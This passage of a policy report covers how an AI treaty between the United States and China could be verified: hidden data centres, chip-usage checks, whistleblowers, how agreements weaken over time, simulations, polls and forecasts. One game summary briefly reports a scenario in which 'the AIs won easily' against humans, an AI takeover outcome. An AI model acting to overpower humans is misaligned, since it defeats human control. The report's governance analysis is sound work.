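| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container |

One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smallest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

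Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They can't rule out that a state trying to do so could have a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Barnett gives the same range for the number of chips it may take to train a frontier model. On the pessimistic reading, a determined state might therefore already be able to hide a facility large enough for a forbidden training run.

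### Checking what the chips are doing

To tell a data centre that serves customers from one that is training a forbidden model, without handing over everything inside, researchers have proposed schemes that mostly follow the same steps:

1. Devices on the cables between chips, called network taps, record the data that passes through.
2. The owner fixes the records with a digital fingerprint, so that nobody can alter them later unnoticed.
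3. Inspectors choose a few records at random.
4. A secure computer that both sides trust, with no outside connection, repeats that work and checks that the results match what the owner declared.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking a random sample of records to keep the cost down. If 1 per cent of the records were false, for example, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling can't reveal work that the taps never recorded, so Baker and colleagues would add power meters. Inspectors would ask for an explanation if a building used far more electricity than its declared work required.

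The secure computer matters because the records could include a company's models and its customers' questions. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. An inspector might learn only that no forbidden training had taken place.

The same records could show which model a data centre was running, and so whether that model had passed the agreed tests. Finding out what people were using the model for would mean scanning their questions and its answers. AI companies already scan for violations of their own rules, but they would struggle to prove to an outsider that their scanning covered everything.

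Most of this equipment has not been built yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, describes a workable scheme that would need new single-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

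Some AI chips already have security features that could log the chips' activity, making taps unnecessary. But China would have to rely on hardware designed by an American company, and the United States would have the same concern about relying on Huawei's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to capture the raw evidence without a processor that both sides must trust. Someone would still have to determine from that evidence whether the owner had complied.

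### People who know

Secret projects need staff, who can disclose them through whistleblower programmes or interviews. These methods require no new technology and can reveal things no sensor would detect, such as an order to keep a building off the register. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a state's AI programme might also need asylum for themselves and their family.

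The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, as it allows inspectors to question staff at the sites they visit. It also allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but no member has made such a demand. A government that suspects cheating may hesitate to start a public dispute it could lose.

These methods intrude on people more than on machines, and a government could misuse interviews to intimidate scientists. How well the methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, had been running for sixteen years when its first major defector reached the West.

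### Checking research

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, and leaves open which kinds. The main difficulty is that much of this research takes little equipment. An earlier study by Barnett found that researchers had used less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is more than an ordinary household owns but less than a tenth of what fits in the 12-metre container. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

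However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a large scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a big cluster. Under an agreement, inspectors would be watching the big clusters, and if they reviewed the code for every training run there, they could notice a method that nobody had published or declared. A state could still use its discoveries in a large facility that inspectors didn't know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

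*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures. Eight are aimed at secret projects and include sting operations and international search warrants. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. For these, Scher favours having an AI read all of an organisation's code and tell inspectors only about suspected violations, which would keep the rest confidential. Somebody would have to make sure the AI saw all the code and nobody had fooled it. Inspectors could also work full-time inside the companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The remaining eight are meant to check what declared chips are doing or to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

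Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements from employees would be easy to start, but checks on how chips are used need much more development. Some of the measures would show a government in detail what its scientists write and say, and Scher warns that the government could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The small number of people involved is encouraging. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers in the world could contribute to the frontier, and most would probably obey a law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Automating research could undo that advantage, because a secret project staffed by AI systems would need little more than chips and would have few human employees who might reveal it.

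### How an agreement weakens with time

Research matters because it can reduce the compute that a forbidden system needs until a hidden facility has enough. Suppose the facility has 1,000 chips, a hundredth of what the system needs. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the facility becomes large enough after ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the hidden facility is large enough |
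|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The threefold and sixtyfold rates are the ends of Barnett's range. The slowest rate in the table applies if research restrictions mostly work, and the gap would then close about seven years later than at the threefold rate. If the owners of the hidden facility also doubled its chips every year, the threefold rate would in effect become sixfold, and the gap would close in 2.6 years.

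An agreement can also weaken even if research makes no progress, because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the added chips cut the time a secret programme needs to catch up from 12 months to under six over two years. Catching up takes 12 months at first, though the follower starts only six months behind, because about four fifths of its earlier progress came from absorbing the leader's advances, and soon after the leader stops there are no new advances to absorb.

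The leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up. If monitoring takes *a* months on average to uncover a secret programme and the follower needs *w* months to catch up, the chance of discovery in time is

1 − e^(−*w*/*a*).

To reach the 32 per cent that deters cheating in Gan's example, monitoring can take 31 months on average at the start, but no more than 15 after two years. Neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for anything faster than 18 months, which is what sets the date when the agreement fails. That date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

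| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't begin |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's example could support. A pause that long would require much cheaper monitoring, or partners who valued the agreement more.

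Gan calls these dates illustrative, and his conclusion depends partly on the assumption that a country wins something decisive by overtaking a rival that has stopped. But in his simulation, a leader that failed to detect the cheating and restarted on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. The rival would therefore gain by cheating only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

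The leader's threat to resume racing also has to be believable. When Gan uses a more pessimistic forecast, in which racing carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race again, so the threat does not deter the follower. Under this forecast, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has reduced the risk of racing.

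His monitoring cost also covers only resources, not security risks. He cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. A superpower can easily afford a few million dollars a year for location servers, but it could endanger itself by letting a rival's inspectors into its military data centres.

### Technology or will?

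People who work on verification disagree about what is holding it back. Some think the tools must come first, because governments can reasonably refuse to sign an agreement that the other side could break unnoticed. Baker and colleagues list a dozen or so unsolved engineering problems.

On the other view, governments that wanted an agreement could check one with what they already have. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical methods don't exist yet, but say that more access, such as physical inspection, can often take their place. In the extreme case, which needs hardly any technology, a government could switch off its AI chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they were off, though it would lose the services those chips provide. For known data centres, then, better devices would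 mainly make verification cheaper and less intrusive.

A dispute in Washington gives some support to people who suspect that technical objections to verification are excuses. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced AI chips are, and a House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The dispute concerns only the location of chips, which is one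 of the easier things to check.

Lack of will is a much weaker explanation for the difficulty of checking small hidden facilities and research. Two governments that wanted to catch every cluster of eight chips still couldn't do it. The main obstacle therefore depends on what an agreement forbids. Lack of will seems to be the main obstacle to a cap on the largest training runs in declared data centres, while a lasting halt to progress would run into technical limits even between governments that wanted one.

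The two shortages also make each other worse. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, asks governments and companies to say which claims they most want to check, because some tools work for only one kind of claim. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has named a limit it would accept, so engineers have to guess. But experts from both countries have begun to discuss the choices together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for research that both sides can trust.

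*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can complete it quickly if they ever decide to. Checks on American chip exports could be its first part. But the Commerce Department bureau that enforces those controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall.

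## What simulations, surveys and forecasts add

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet had to accept or refuse a verifiable limit on advanced AI, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence of what leaders would do. They have run simulations in which people play the leaders, paid participants to race each other in experiments, polled voters and collected forecasts.

### Playing the leaders

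Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the AI race. It usually has four teams, playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had failed. His team also built an online version but finds games played in person more instructive.

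By 2024 the game's facilitators had run 43 games over four years, mostly for people who work in policy, technology or research. Players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. Games that ended well almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators thought a good outcome was most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust and then signed a treaty with verification and enforcement. These are impressions from many games, so they don't show how often races end in agreement. Outside the games, leaders had acknowledged the danger by the end of 2023, but they have not since built that trust or signed such a treaty.

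A player's account of two other exercises, based on a game from the AI Futures Project, suggests that the outcome depends on which country is worried about AI. In one game, the American president was more alarmed about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be, and led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In the other, the alarmed and competent government was China's, which considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Everyone else acted as the players thought their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States, which fits the gap in compute. Two games are very little evidence, however. They show what might follow if a president wanted a pause, but not how likely that is, because the script decided who would be worried.

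Other exercises simulate a single government. In the Day After AGI series from RAND, an American research organisation, participants play the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. A simulated national security adviser presents them with a crisis that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. They work out what it means, discuss the options their staff have prepared and recommend a response. RAND has reported on four runs of one scenario. The games have no Chinese team, so they can show whether Americans would think of contacting the Chinese government but not whether it would respond.

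The exercise closest to real decisions took place in 2022, when Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had officials from several agencies simulate an AI race with China in the White House Situation Room. The possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. The results are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether they influenced the chip controls of October 2022.

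Players may coordinate more or less readily than real leaders would. Someone who spends an afternoon on a game about AI disasters probably takes the danger more seriously than the average minister. The rivals also sit a few metres apart, share a language and can reach in ten minutes the kind of agreement that took the START negotiators nine years. No player loses an election or a share offering by holding back. But players don't suffer the disasters they cause, so games may instead produce more recklessness than real life. The designers also decide how dangerous the AI is. If the rules make an unchecked race end badly, players will conclude that coordination is necessary whether or not that is true.

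### Racing for money

Experiments are less realistic but give researchers more control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play rival companies online for money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and 44 per cent of the players they analysed were from South Africa.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average race would last nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The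 chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The rules imply these average earnings, in points, for a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe:

| The player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
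| Unsafe throughout | 109 | 49 | 12 |

People were almost equally careful at 90 per cent and at 60, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted more care at 90. The table suggests one reason, which is that always choosing unsafe is ruinous at 90 per cent, but choosing it occasionally earns almost as much as it does at 60. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, did choose unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions both support this one.) Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices in the race.

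The rival's previous choice predicted a player's behaviour better. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then do so about 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers found this pattern after their predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link to the rival's last move shrinks by about half and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe after a round in which both had played safe, but that result is barely significant and depends on whether the analysis includes their first move. After their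 own unsafe move, players who were behind were, if anything, less likely to choose unsafe again.

The experiment can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every player had a competitor. The players couldn't make agreements, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the feared AI disaster would hurt everyone. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, though the failed predictions make it less likely that the funding biased the results.

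Still, the copying matches how AI companies behave. Their safety policies contain clauses about less careful rivals, and OpenAI decided to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators. If people copy restraint as readily as recklessness, whoever moves first has a good deal of influence. A useful next experiment would let players promise to hold back and pay to inspect each other, then count how many promises they keep.

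### What voters want

In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development.

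CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's position than to that of people who want a ban. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

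Polls about AI are more informative when they make people choose between caution and speed, because respondents can otherwise favour both safety and an American lead. Majorities have favoured caution in these polls too. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). Gallup found that only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development if it meant weaker rules on safety and data security, while 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans supported keeping the rules even if AI developed more slowly. In an April 2026 survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling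 Behind China)*. A poll that TIME reported in 2024 also found large majorities sceptical of racing China without regulation, though the group behind it campaigns for AI safety.

Americans give more competitive answers to other questions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked 2,000 people how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI, and describes the answer as "a resounding yes". The question didn't cover what they would give up for the lead. Many Americans also doubt that their country has it. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of adults from 22 to 28 June, three times as many people said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. Voters who think their country is already behind might see an equal slowdown as accepting defeat. Or they may want to slow down regardless, in which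 case their support is firmer than it looks.

All these polls cover the pace of AI or rules at home, but a treaty also raises the question of whether the other side would keep it. According to America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 66 per cent of Democrats. After considering the threat of Chinese leadership in AI, the share who wanted to develop it as quickly as possible rose to 33 per cent. The poll is at least two years old and comes from a partisan source, but it suggests that distrust of China could weaken public support for a treaty. Opponents would only need to persuade voters that China would cheat, not that AI is safe. Inspections are therefore important for public support as well as for military reasons.

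All of these respondents are American. International surveys have generally found that people in China are much more hopeful about AI than Americans are, but people who are hopeful about AI might either support or oppose a joint limit on it. Public opinion also has less influence on China's government than on the US government.

AI researchers have been less united than American voters. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. The survey took place well before AI began to do much of the leading companies' research. The researchers' preferences are also weak evidence of whether they expected governments to cooperate.

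The polls only loosely match the politics of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the subject. AI decided few votes in November, though a majority that large would normally frighten politicians. Many voters who disapprove seem not to base their vote on the issue.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters are much less hopeful than the polls might suggest. In June 2026 users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. That estimate predates the autumn's dialogue, so a somewhat higher figure would be reasonable now.

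Forecasts on related questions vary with the wording:

| Event | When people made the forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| US and China both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| US and China both sign such a treaty | 2024 | 35% by 2030, 58% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |
| International moratorium on the most advanced AI, with serious enforcement | March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 |

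The treaty figures come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and a companion question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. In 2024 the forecast for both countries being party to a treaty by 2040 was 37 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for both signing one. Together, these forecasts imply that a signed treaty has only about an even chance of binding both countries. There is a precedent in START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but which never entered into force.

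The July 2025 figures also imply that the chance of a treaty is about 4.6 per cent a year until 2030 and falls to about 3 per cent a year after that. Forecasters may think, like Barnett, that the opportunity will pass, or they may be less willing to adjust their forecasts for more distant dates.

The moratorium figure is from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a prediction market that uses play money. Its terms, the strictest in the table, require a formal public agreement or coordinated policy that halts training or deployment beyond some threshold, and exclude voluntary guidelines. A straight line between the Metaculus figures for 2030 and 2035 gives about 28 per cent for a treaty that only monitors AI by the same date. Manifold's 23 per cent is close to that, although a halt ought to be much less likely than monitoring. Few people have traded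 on the Manifold question, so its figure is probably less reliable than the Metaculus one.

Only one of these forecasts has reached its deadline. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 1 per cent chance that both countries would be party to an AI treaty by the start of 2025, and they weren't. That outcome was easy to predict, so it is no evidence that 19 per cent is right for 2030.

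Specialists made firmer predictions just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule out the possibility either. A week later, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote "Expect little agreement" in *AI Safety*. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

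Campbell's prediction was closest to the outcome, since the two governments announced a dialogue and promised an incident channel but accepted no limit. Lewis and colleagues were right about the substance. The Atlantic Council hedged its forecast so much that it could not have been wrong. None of the three headline predictions included a probability, so they can't be scored as the Metaculus forecasts can. Four days after the visit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts still described a shared danger overshadowed by competition.
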